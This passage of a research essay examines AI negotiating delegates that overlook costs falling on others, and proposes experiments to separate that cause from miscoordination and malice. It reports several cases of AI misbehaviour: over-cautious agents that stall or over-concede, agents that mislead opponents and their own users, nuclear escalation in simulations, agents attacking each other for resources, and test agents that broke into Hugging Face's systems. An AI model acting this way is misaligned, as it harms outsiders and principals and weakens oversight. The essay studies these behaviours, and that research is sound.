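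Sourbut and colleagues prove that even with perfect control, the game's only equilibrium can be almost as bad for the principals as possible. This can happen even when the delegates' aims are nearly identical, if they have enough options to choose from.

If the delegates also cooperate perfectly, the outcome will be Pareto-optimal, meaning no principal could do better without another doing worse. But it may not be the best outcome for the principals as a group. Suppose one deal gives the supplier $40,000 and the buyer $70,000, and another gives them $60,000 and $45,000. The first is worth more in total. But if the supplier's system scores two points for each thousand dollars and the buyer's system scores one, their combined score is 150 for the first deal and 165 for the second, so they choose the second. Each system is still perfectly aligned with its own firm, because doubling a system's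 scores doesn't change how it ranks outcomes.

Sourbut and colleagues also tried to estimate their measures from data, and found alignment much easier to estimate than skill. Their method compares the payoffs of delegates and principals over a sample of outcomes. In the lawsuit, those payoffs differ only if the case goes to trial. If every case in the sample settled, the supplier's system would appear perfectly aligned. The sample therefore has to include some fights, or at least simulated ones, to reveal that a system ignores their cost.

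The game doesn't include third parties, so none of the four measures would change if a trial also cost the subcontractors 10,000. Sourbut and colleagues suggest extending the model to cases where principals and delegates don't match one to one, but the model would need a further addition to cover people who have no delegate and no say in the dispute.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the law of agency includes a third party, but this is usually the person who does business with the delegate. The rules help a seller, for example, find out whose money is behind an offer. Such rules do little for the subcontractors, who aren't doing business with the supplier's system. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found a similar gap in practice. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but the people affected were rarely notified or given a way to challenge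 what the agent had done.

### Costly by whose lights?

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton distinguishes two kinds of conflict between systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities or better). The first is costly for the AIs themselves, meaning that some other outcome would have been better for all of them. The second is costly "by our lights" but not by theirs. He attributes the first kind mainly to private information, an inability to commit to a settlement, and miscoordination.

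AIs can also fight because no outcome is better than conflict for all of them. Clifton says this might happen through pure spite or unforgivingness. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept anything less than its preferred settlement. He considers both spite and unforgivingness unlikely, and treats them as extremes on a scale of "conflict-prone preferences". Milder preferences of this kind, including a taste for risk, leave fewer settlements that every side would accept and make the other causes of conflict more dangerous.

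His examples don't include plain indifference to cost, but he presents them as only some of the ways this could happen. If both delegates ignore their own side's costs, there is no split that both prefer to war, so war is costless by their standards, however much it destroys by ours. If only one of them ignores its side's costs, there are still splits that both prefer to war, so war is costly by their standards too. Indifference is then just one of the milder preferences that make war more likely.

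The delegate with a budget of 10 fits the costless category more clearly. It wanted at least 65, its opponent would concede no more than 60, and neither wanted to hurt the other. Better information would not have helped, and a binding treaty would have helped only if it replaced the war with a lottery. Clifton's discussion of risk-seeking comes close to this case, but the delegate's designers never gave it a taste for risk; it maximised an average that left out part of the loss.

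Indifference also seems easier to produce by accident than spite. Clifton suggests that spite could emerge when developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, since harming an opponent then improves an agent's rank. Removing such contests from training would remove that pressure, but an objective that leaves out legal fees could still make a system indifferent to them, even if it had never faced an opponent in training.

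Clifton's other category is unendorsed conflict, which results from decisions that none of the AIs' principals would endorse after proper reflection. The original lawsuit qualifies because the supplier's managers would have taken the buyer's offer. If the supplier can pass its legal costs on to subcontractors, its managers may approve of the trial even after proper reflection, in which case the conflict no longer fits this category. Only the subcontractors would object, and their objection doesn't count under the definition because they aren't principals.

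When a principal deliberately chooses a stubborn delegate, it is harder to say whether a resulting fight is unendorsed. Once the fight is about to begin, the principal would prefer a settlement, but may still endorse the earlier decision to choose a delegate that refuses to settle. The answer depends on which decision the principal reflects on.

### Delegates that count costs too heavily

A delegate can also give the costs of conflict too much weight. Developers train language models to avoid causing harm, and a model might therefore concede in negotiations where its principal would be better off standing firm. In the dispute where war costs A 10 and A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, war is worth 50 to A, but a delegate with a cost weight of 3 will accept any settlement above 30. An opponent that knows this can offer slightly more than 30, leaving A almost 20 worse off than if it had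 fought.

Concern for other people could make the delegate concede more. Suppose it still wants the largest share for A, but counts everyone's losses as fully as A's own. If A would lose 10 in a war, B another 10 and the neighbouring countries 40, the delegate would concede the entire 100 to avoid it. The neighbours might welcome such a delegate on one side, but B could take everything by threatening a war, and A's leaders would probably replace the delegate with one that gave less weight to other people's losses.

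Survival pressure can make a delegate too cautious even if nobody trains it to avoid harm. In an example from Jarne Ornia and colleagues, an assistant with a small budget and a very long conversation ahead keeps asking for more detail. That earns it 1 per round, while the moderate answer would earn 7 on average. The caution is rational for the assistant, because an early mistake would make it lose all the later rounds, but the user gets a long series of vague questions.

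Too much caution is harder to notice than a needless fight. When a delegate concedes too much, the dispute ends peacefully and the two principals together lose nothing, because one gains whatever the other gives up. The principal that gave up too much might find out only by comparing the settlement with what it could have expected from fighting. If a firm judged its system by how rarely disputes went to court, it would count each of these settlements as a success.

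## What have AI agents done when someone else pays?

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether AI agents fight more when someone else bears the losses. Such a test would keep the total losses from a fight the same and change only who bears them: the agent, its principal or an outsider. Researchers have instead studied language models that attack each other for their own benefit, gamble after losing, negotiate for users or cheat on request.

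Liang and Xu's test of false figures for the cost of delay came closest to testing what agents do when someone else pays, because it changed only the delegate's cost weight. But that cost was the wait before a deal, and the models almost always reached a deal eventually.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which one model pays for queries whose answers mainly help the model that acts after it. The first model may make too little effort, but the two have nothing to fight over.

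### War games without a principal

Language models often attack each other even when both rank peace above war. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. In each period, every player chose whether to attack or do nothing, without seeing the others' choices, and the first attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst, without numerical values: attacking a passive opponent, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the opponent attacked.

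| Version of the game (80 games each) | Games that ended in war | Average peaceful periods before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Two players, unknown length, public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two players, known length of ten periods | 100% | 1.7 |

If the players know that the tenth period is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it. Each should therefore attack in the ninth, and by the same reasoning in the eighth, and so on back to the first. The models only partly followed this reasoning, keeping the peace for an average of 1.7 periods before a player attacked.

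Unpaid costs can't explain these wars. The prompt gave each player only its own outcomes to care about, and it ranked mutual attack below mutual restraint. A player that expects an attack does better to attack as well, so mistrust alone can start a war. The players also had nothing to divide and no way to sign an agreement. Non-binding public messages reduced the share of wars by 22.5 percentage points. Some wars may therefore have been miscoordination, in which players wanted peace and attacked only because they couldn't tell whether their opponent wanted it too.

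### Bets by models that are losing

A leader who expects to lose office has a reason to take a bad gamble, and language models also take bad gambles after a loss. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, by giving each 100 dollars to play a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the bet 30 per cent of the time, so players lost an average of 10 per cent of each bet, and their best choice was to stop at once.

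With a fixed bet of 10 dollars, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1 per cent of its games. When the models could bet anything from 5 to 100 dollars, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5 to 72 per cent. After a single loss, the share of their remaining money that they bet rose by an average of 58 per cent. This average overstates the typical increase because Lee and colleagues counted every decrease as zero. With fixed bets, the share rose by 10 per cent, only because 10 dollars is a larger share of 90 dollars than of 100.

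Being able to change the bet after losing mattered more than being able to bet a lot. Llama went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games with a fixed bet of 70 dollars, 5 per cent when it chose its own bet once and had to keep it, and 85 per cent when it could choose again every round. It usually quit after its first loss when it couldn't change its bet.

In another task, the models chose between a safe exit and three losing investments. Lee and colleagues found that asking a model to set its own profit goal raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to about 36 per cent, while an instruction to maximise reward made no difference. Such a goal is like a pass mark: only reaching it counts, so a losing bet can be worthwhile. For example, a slot-machine player who wants to turn 100 dollars into 300 succeeds 30 per cent of the time by betting everything at once, but only about 8 per cent of the time with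 a series of 10-dollar bets.

The models did not gamble like this. Even with a limit of 70 dollars, GPT-4o-mini bet an average of 15 to 20 dollars a round for 17 to 20 rounds, a poor way to reach an ambitious target. Models with a profit goal also raised that goal during play in about half of their investment games, whereas a leader gambling for resurrection would stop once their position was safe. The models bet only their own balance, with no opponent and no principal, so nobody else bore their losses.

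In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested models that were losing a dispute with an opponent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored at 1,000 on a scale the models couldn't see. Using tactical nuclear weapons scored 450.

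Twelve of the games had a deadline, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in them. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude reached about 850 in both kinds of game, but it won all six of its open-ended games and only two of six with a deadline.

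Imminent defeat seems to have contributed to GPT-5.2's escalation. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11, when GPT-5.2 threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won. GPT-5.2 was also losing its open-ended games, but in those it usually stayed restrained until it had lost. It therefore took both a weak position and little remaining time to make GPT-5.2 escalate, much as Jarne Ornia and colleagues' theory of agents with small budgets would predict.

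This may not be gambling for resurrection, for two reasons. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a struggle over a regime's survival, so the stakes may have changed along with the time limit. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two, though he thinks each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to point to the deadline as the cause. The escalation may also have been a good bet, since GPT-5.2 won most of its deadline games. A player that usually wins by escalating has reason to do so even when its position isn't desperate.

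The all-out wars are weaker evidence than they seem. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose levels below all-out nuclear war (950 and 725), but a rule that simulated accidents raised its choice to 1,000, the level for all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike.

No model made a concession in any game, although the list of actions included eight, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to give in, or that models treat every concession as a disaster for their reputation. The scoring may be a simpler explanation. Every game had a winner and a loser, so a player that limited the damage by conceding would still have lost.

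The simulation didn't vary who would suffer in a war. But in one game, GPT-5.2 described its nuclear attack as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". Its reasoning took harm to outsiders into account, but not enough to rule out the attack.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put two agents side by side in a simulated world with little energy left and no source of more. Each could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in half, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83 per cent of trials.

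When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. The reported rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials for each figure. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks in six trials to one in six, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twelve.

An attacker in this world harms its victim and loses nothing itself. That is ordinary predation, and the two agents had so little energy left that there was little to bargain over. In a separate experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when it crossed a lethal zone. Here a threat to the agent made it more cautious than its instructions allowed, and whoever wanted the treasure lost out.

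### Bargaining for someone else

Models that negotiate for others rarely fail to reach a deal, but their principals can still lose through delay and bad terms. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract game, the models took an average of 2.98 rounds to settle, compared with 1.25 for fully rational players. For a principal that loses 30 per cent of a deal's value with each extra round, a deal in the third round is worth 49 per cent of the same deal in the first.

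Liang and Xu report that delay alone wasted between 21 and 34 per cent of the value that an ideal deal would have produced, depending on how heavily they penalised each round. Poor contracts and missed deals brought the total loss to between 25 and 39 per cent. The strongest models were the slowest, taking 3.25 rounds against 2.75 for the weakest, but they also agreed on better contracts.

This isn't a clear case of unpaid costs, because the prompts stated the cost of delay and included it in the payoff. A model that still bargained slowly probably either lacked skill or didn't use the figure. Liang and Xu also treat the losses as a stress test, since a round between two models takes seconds and may cost a real firm very little.

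Some principals would have been better off if their delegate had refused to settle. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, despite instructions to reject them. Mid-range models did so in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest never did.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) found similar harm in a wider range of disputes, including refunds, medical bills and rental deposits. Liu tested 17 open-weight models against a scripted opponent. In 48 per cent of the agreements they reached, the models broke at least one duty to the principal, for example by accepting terms worse than the principal's limit, agreeing to something without the necessary approval or revealing a secret.

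One rule-based agent normally captured 70 per cent of the available gains, but it got nothing when it added one sentence telling the opponent the worst terms its principal would accept. The language models revealed this limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations. Liu's scripted opponent always took full advantage of this information, which today's models often fail to do, so the losses would probably be smaller in practice. Liu also ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, and they may do better with more.

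Contact with the principal can make a delegate more aggressive. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, 2026) ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games, using eight recent models. In half of the negotiations, one side's agent could consult a user, played by another language model, and needed the user's consent to a final deal. In the other half, the agents had only written instructions.

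The side with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. It earned 26 per cent more in a game where two players split 100 dollars and, if they reach a deal, one can gain only at the other's expense. The share of agents that misled or wrongly pressured the other side also roughly doubled. One agent, for instance, threatened to go to other buyers when there were none. In 14.3 per cent of games, agents misled or pressured their own users.

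Pan and colleagues found no correlation between this misconduct and earnings. When the user sent only neutral stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared but the misconduct remained. A firm therefore can't assume that its delegate will treat others better just because a person is available to supervise it.

However, the user's presence did not change who bore the loss from a failed negotiation. An agent with a user also had to ask what the user wanted, while the other agents received that information at the start. The study relied on a language model to identify misconduct.

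In Project Deal, Anthropic let Claude agents trade employees' real belongings, with no person taking part in the bargaining. Liang and Xu report that the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. According to Liu, users didn't notice the difference. When one employee got a higher price, another employee paid it, so this was a transfer and not a costly conflict. But a principal who can't tell a good bargain from a poor one is also unlikely to notice that a delegate has ignored some of the costs.

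### People who give the instructions

A delegate may leave out a cost because its principal prefers not to mention it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, whether or not the report was true. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it.

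| How participants reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing an explicit rule for each number | 75% |
| By choosing examples to train the program | 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial let people profit from a lie without spelling it out. Similarly, a manager who tells a negotiating system to win as much money as possible never has to write that the subcontractors' losses don't matter. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues measured how far the reports exceeded the true rolls.

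The models also followed dishonest instructions more often than people did. When participants' instructions asked for complete dishonesty, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. Human agents complied with about 25 to 40 per cent of such requests across two tasks, even though they earned more for following instructions.

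In the other task, cheating hurt a charity. Participants earned money and declared their income, and a 35 per cent tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. The models complied with about 60 per cent of requests for complete evasion, compared with about 95 per cent of requests for complete dishonesty in the die-roll task. The models may have given some weight to the charity's loss, but the task also changed from reporting dice to paying tax, and Köbis and colleagues suggest that well-known norms about tax made the models more careful.

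Agents complied least with requests to cheat when the user's instructions ended with an explicit ban on that specific form of cheating. General reminders about fairness were less effective. In the tax task, people cheated slightly more through machines than through other people, asking machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents to declare 85 per cent. Köbis and colleagues found no clear difference between machine and human agents in the dice task.

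These experiments are about responsibility rather than conflict, since nobody in them had an opponent or an offer to refuse. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* provides some evidence on how others respond to delegation. Participants were about as generous when someone had chosen to hand a decision to a language model as when the model had taken over at random (0.53 and 0.55 on an index of prosocial behaviour). If people don't penalise the choice to delegate, a principal may lose little by letting a machine do the unpleasant part.

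### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, interpreted the agents as mainly trying to understand how the test would score them.

The agents pursued something useful to them and harmed a company that had no part in the test. Their score presumably included no deduction for that harm. If they recognised the harm at all, they did not give it enough weight to stop.

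Hugging Face and the agents had no dispute to settle, though. The company did not know that the agents wanted anything, nobody made an offer, and the agents had nothing to give up in return for a payment. Without two sides that could make a deal, there is no bargaining range, so the break-in isn't a conflict in the sense used here. It is more like a factory polluting a river because its managers don't pay for the damage downstream.

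Malice and miscoordination don't explain this attack well either. In METR's account, the agents' motive had nothing to do with hurting Hugging Face, and the two sides weren't trying to agree on anything. OpenAI hadn't asked for the break-in, so the agents were probably serving their principal badly as well as harming an outsider. Better obedience to OpenAI might have prevented the attack.

### How directly the evidence bears on conflict

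None of these experiments or events directly shows a delegate refusing an available deal because it did not count a loss that fell on someone else.

| Evidence | Who bore the loss | Was there a deal to refuse? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and Xu's false figures for the cost of delay | The delegate's principal | Yes, but refusal mostly brought delay | Suggestive |
| Payne's nuclear crises | Simulated countries | Concessions were possible, but every game had a loser | Suggestive for gambling for resurrection |
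| Köbis and colleagues' tax task | A charity | No | Suggestive for ignored third-party costs |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | An outside company | No | Direct for harm to outsiders, only analogous for conflict |
| Pan and colleagues' negotiations with a user present | Mostly the other side | Yes, but who paid for failure stayed the same | Analogous |
| Chupilkin's war game | The players themselves | No | Analogous |
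| Lee and colleagues' gambling tasks | The model's own balance | No | Analogous |
| Masumori and Ikegami's fights over energy | The victim | Hardly | Analogous |

The high rate of agreement in delegated bargaining is not much evidence against the theory either. In the games that Liang and Xu and Pan and colleagues used, both sides got nothing if talks failed, and the instructions made avoiding that loss part of the delegates' goal. A delegate whose instructions leave out that loss could behave quite differently, even with the same model and opponent.

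## How can a test tell unpaid costs from miscoordination and malice?

To find out whether a delegate fights because someone else bears the losses, a tester can change who bears them and keep everything else the same. This test is a proposal, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

### Changing who pays

In the dispute over 100, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and war costs each side 10. An AI delegate bargains for A and scores one point for each unit of the prize it wins. A simple program plays B and makes one final offer, which the delegate accepts or refuses. The prompt gives the odds and the costs, and the tester guarantees that B will honour its offer. The delegate therefore has nothing to find out about B, no reason to doubt the offer and no need to guess B's next move.

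The tester runs three versions, which differ in who bears the loss of 10 that war causes on A's side. In the first, the tester subtracts the loss from the delegate's own score. In the second, it comes out of A's funds and doesn't affect the score. In the third, a neighbouring country with no part in the dispute bears it.

A risk-neutral delegate with cost weight k accepts any offer above 60 − 10k. If L is the lowest offer it accepts, then

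k = (60 − L) / 10

A lowest accepted offer of 50 means that the delegate counts the cost in full, 58 means a weight of 0.2, and 60 means that it ignores the cost. The comparison between payers matters more than any single figure:

| Delegate | L if its own score pays | L if its principal pays | L if a third party pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about its score | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Cares only about its principal | 60 | 50 | 60 |
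| Counts the 10 whoever pays | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Ignores the 10 whoever pays | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The 60 in the first column of the second row is for a perfectly loyal delegate, which would sacrifice its own points because A loses nothing from war in that version. A real delegate might treat its score as a measure of A's interests and accept 50 instead. The last row is weak evidence of unpaid costs, because a delegate that misread the prompt or enjoyed risk could produce the same figures.

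There are two ways to find the lowest offer a model will accept. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) asks the model for the smallest amount it would take. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats each offer 100 times and looks for the lowest one that the model accepts more than half the time. The second method is safer. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran an auction in which bidders do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. One model did so in all 30 trials, while another usually came close but bid the exact value only once. A model's stated minimum could be off by a similar amount.

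With a war cost of 10 for each side, misjudging L by one point changes the estimated weight by 0.1. With a cost of 30, the same error changes it by only about 0.03, so a tester should set the war cost high.

Each offer should also come in a fresh conversation. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes agents' choices with a payoff function that includes a weight on other agents' payoffs, and this weight changes from round to round as the agents learn about each other. The weight an agent gives to costs could change in the same way during a long negotiation.

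### What each cause predicts

When two delegates bargain freely, a fight can have several causes. To tell them apart, a tester can change one condition at a time and count how often the delegates fight. The table gives the prediction for each cause acting alone. Every row except the first assumes that the delegates give full weight to all costs, whoever bears them.

| Cause | The payer changes | The delegates can talk | Each side learns the other's strength and costs | A referee enforces deals | The delegate can pay to harm the other side for no gain |
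|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid costs | Fewer fights if it counts the new payer's losses | No change | No change | No change | Declines |
| Miscoordination | No change | Fewer fights | No change | No change | Declines |
| Private information | No change | Little change | Fewer fights | No change | Declines |
| Inability to commit | No change | Little change | No change | Fewer fights | Declines |
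| Malice | No change | No change | No change | No change | Pays |

Unpaid costs are seldom the only cause of a conflict, though. In the earlier example where B did not know A's strength, either telling B the truth or making A's decision-maker count the cost would have prevented the war. So if fighting drops after the two sides share information, unpaid costs may still have been a cause. Ruling them out requires a test that changes who bears the losses.

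Experiments with people support the prediction about enforcement. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), two players, A and B, bargained over 10 points, and war cost each of them 2. If they fought immediately, each could seize 5 points. If they fought later, A could seize 7 and B only 3. B would therefore end up with 3 after costs by fighting immediately, but could expect only 1 by waiting, because A had no reason to offer more than B would get from a later war. In some rounds the computer held A to its first demand, so A could not demand more once it grew stronger. The inability to commit sharply increased conflict, while knowing each other's costs made no significant difference.

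Players in *Rationalist Experiments on War* always paid for their own wars, in points worth 50 cents each. An experimenter could test whether players count costs that fall on someone else by taking the 2-point cost of war from another participant's earnings. When deals are enforced, a B player who counted that loss would accept a deal worth 3 points, while one who ignored it would hold out for 5.

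The prediction about talking is less reliable. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) studied a similar game in which power shifts towards one side, and found that communication reduced wars there too. Those wars arose from a commitment problem, so a drop in fighting after talks doesn't prove that miscoordination was the cause. It also found that high fighting costs almost eliminated war when the rising side's first offer was large enough. If unpaid costs matter, raising the cost of fighting should have much less effect on a decider who doesn't count it.

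Whether one or both players attack can also help identify the cause of a war. In Chupilkin's war game between language models, public messages made war less common. Without messages, about half of the wars began with both players attacking at once. With messages, most of the wars that still occurred began with one player attacking an opponent that held back. Messages seem to have helped mainly where both players would have attacked, as one would expect if they feared each other. Temptation could explain the one-sided attacks, since the prompt ranked attacking an opponent that held back as the best possible outcome for the attacker.

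The referee should enforce only deals that both sides have accepted. Clifton warns that greater ability to commit can increase conflict, because each side may bind itself to a demand before it knows what the other has demanded. A tester who let delegates do this could cause miscoordination while trying to remove a different problem.

### Offering a chance to do harm

Economists already have a way to test for malice. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), human participants received tokens worth 40 pence and could spend them to reduce another person's bonus. The instructions made clear that nobody would gain money from it. An AI delegate could face the same choice, giving up one point for every five points that B loses.

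That price comes from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), where a model could give up 6 points to take 30 from its partner. It had this option only after giving the partner 50 points and receiving nothing back, so a model that used it may have wanted to punish selfishness. Models may even punish on behalf of others. *Outraged AI* (2025) let them pay to punish a player for how that player had treated someone else. A test for malice therefore needs an opponent who has wronged nobody, and the test should take place before the bargaining starts.

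Rivalry can also look like malice. In *neuralFOMO* (2025), the model Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score, and its stated reason was to improve its relative position. To rule out rivalry, a test should start B so far behind that losing more points could not change who is ahead. If the delegate still gives up points to harm B, the harm itself is probably its goal.

The price must also fall on someone whose losses the delegate counts. If it fell on A and the delegate ignored A's losses, the delegate would treat harming B as free and might press the button for no particular reason.

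Malice can lower a delegate's estimated cost weight. Suppose a delegate counts A's costs in full but also values each point that B loses at 0.2 points. War is worth 50 to A and leaves B with 30 on average. An offer of 53.3 to A would leave B with 46.7, so war would take a further 16.7 from B. The delegate values that loss at 3.3, which raises the value of war to 53.3, so it refuses any lower offer. A tester who ignored malice would estimate its cost weight at about 0.67 instead of 1. If the delegate valued B's losses as highly as A's gains, it would refuse anything below 60, just like a delegate that ignores costs.

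A delegate that won't give up one point to destroy five of B's values each point B loses at no more than 0.2 points. Malice that weak can explain a fall in the estimated weight from 1 to 0.67, but not to 0. As a second check, the tester can raise B's cost of war from 10 to 20. A delegate that ignores the costs of war will still accept 60, while one that values B's losses as highly as A's gains will hold out for 65.

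### Adding a pass mark

A different change can detect gambling for resurrection. Suppose B offers 55. A delegate that counts the cost should accept, since war is worth only 50. The tester then gives the delegate a starting score and tells it that it passes only if it finishes with at least 150. The war cost of 10 comes off its score.

| Starting score | Score after settling | Score after war | Best choice with the pass mark | Best choice without it |
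|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 155 | 190 or 90 | Settle | Settle |
| 90 | 145 | 180 or 80 | Fight | Settle |
| 20 | 75 | 110 or 10 | Neither helps | Settle |

A delegate that gambles for resurrection should fight when it starts with 90 points, because a settlement would leave it just short of the threshold and a victory would get it there. When it starts with 20, even victory is not enough, so a small bonus for each point would make it settle. A delegate that simply became more reckless as its position worsened would also fight from 20, probably more readily. The contrast depends on the delegate having only this one gamble available. In Goemans and Fey's model, leaders choose how much risk to take, so a leader far below the threshold can pick a riskier gamble that might still reach it.

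The pass mark also separates gambling from indifference to cost. With a starting score of 90, the cost of war could rise to 40 before victory stopped being enough to pass. Until then, it makes no difference to a gambling delegate whether the cost falls on its own score or on A. An indifferent delegate would refuse 55 even without a pass mark, but should accept it if the cost falls on someone whose losses it counts.

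The tester should set the delegate's goal and limit the test to a single decision, so that the delegate can't raise the goal during play, as models often did in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

### Fairness, risk and mistakes

In the base example, a delegate that counts costs in full accepts an offer of 50, but 50 is also an even split. People often refuse unequal offers in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, and *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) attributes this to a dislike of inequality and to moral reasoning. A delegate that insisted on half the prize would accept 50 no matter who bore the costs of war, so it would look as if it counted everyone's costs.

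Changing the odds shows whether a delegate that insists on 50 is ignoring costs or has another reason. If A has only a 30 per cent chance of winning, a delegate that counts the cost accepts anything above 20, and one that ignores it accepts anything above 30. A delegate that still insisted on 50 would have an estimated cost weight of −2. A negative weight means that something other than the delegate's treatment of costs is affecting its choices.

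Attitude to risk can distort the estimate even more. A delegate that valued amounts by their square root, like the cautious decider in the earlier example, would accept 36 even if it ignored the cost of war entirely, and the formula would give that cost a weight of 2.4. A delegate that enjoyed risk could seem to ignore costs that it counts in full.

The tester could measure risk attitude separately. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) gives models a lottery game as well as an ultimatum game. In the payer test, the delegate could first choose between a series of certain amounts and a 60 per cent chance of 100, with no opponent and no costs. If it switched to the certain amount at 36, 36 would replace 60 in the formula. The tester could also remove the risk by replacing the war with an arbitrator who always awards A 60 and charges each side 10. This check is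 cleaner but less like a war.

A delegate might also refuse 55 because it can't work out what war is worth. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a way to separate unwillingness from incompetence. Ten copies of a model each needed information that the others held. Sharing had no downside for them, and their instructions were to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 could do the work but often failed to share what it knew. It completed only 17 per cent as many tasks as an ideal team. That rose to 95 per cent when a program answered all requests for information, but was 15 per cent when a program made the requests and o3 only had to answer them.

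However, automating one side may change behaviour. The smaller o3-mini managed 50 per cent without help but only 17 per cent when a program made its requests, although perfect requests should have made the task easier. A simpler check for the payer test is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, what war is worth to A after costs. If it answers 50 but refuses 55 when bargaining, poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason.

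### A score that pays nothing

Language models receive no money, so taking 10 points off a delegate's score may not matter to it. *Artificial Effort* (2026) is designed to test whether models respond to an offer of pay that they will never receive. There is some evidence that nominal rewards can matter. Yadav and colleagues found that a small in-game bonus for sharing information greatly improved cooperation among models that had withheld information.

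Varying the charge on the delegate's score in the payer test can show, for each model, whether the score influences its bargaining. As the charge rises from 10 to 30, the delegate's lowest accepted offer should fall from 50 to 30. If that offer doesn't change, the score has no influence, and the first version of the test is useless for that model.

In a stronger version of the test, a developer could train three copies of a small model on the same disputes and subtract the cost of war from only one copy's reward. The text given to the other two would say that the principal or a neighbour had borne the cost. The cost would then affect what the first copy learned, rather than being only a number in its prompt. Neither version can establish that a model suffers a loss as a person does, because the test measures only how the stated loss affects the model's choices.

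### Wording and suspicion

Even a harmless change to a prompt can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed 14.9 per cent of the time. When they only reworded a sentence, it changed 14.1 per cent of the time, and the difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from chance. Replacing "your principal" with "a neighbouring country" could likewise affect a delegate's choices for reasons unrelated to who bears the losses.

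Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the effect of the edit being tested with that of a paraphrase that changes about as much of the text. They also suggest testing for a shift in the expected direction and measuring the probability the model gives each answer, because a fall from 95 to 85 per cent matters even if the final answer stays the same. This approach suits the payer test because the theory predicts the direction of the shift. A delegate that cares about its score should accept lower offers when the losses from conflict are deducted from that score.

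Models also fill in details that the prompt leaves out. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) varied the prices of 40 grocery products and asked a model whether it would buy them. When a price rose, the model also assumed that competing products cost more and that the customer had paid more last time. As the price rose, the model at first bought more, while people in a matching survey bought less. A delegate told that a neighbouring country will pay for war might similarly assume that this country is rich, or that it has agreed to pay.

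Gui and Toubia propose telling the model how the experiment works, which improved results for every model they tested. But experimenters usually hide an experiment's purpose, because a delegate that knows the tester is studying payers may try to give the desired answer. As a compromise, the tester can tell the delegate that a random draw chose the payer and that everything else is the same, without saying what result is expected. If the estimated weights are similar with and without this sentence, the wording probably isn't responsible for them. If they differ, repeating the test can't show which prompt gives the right answer.

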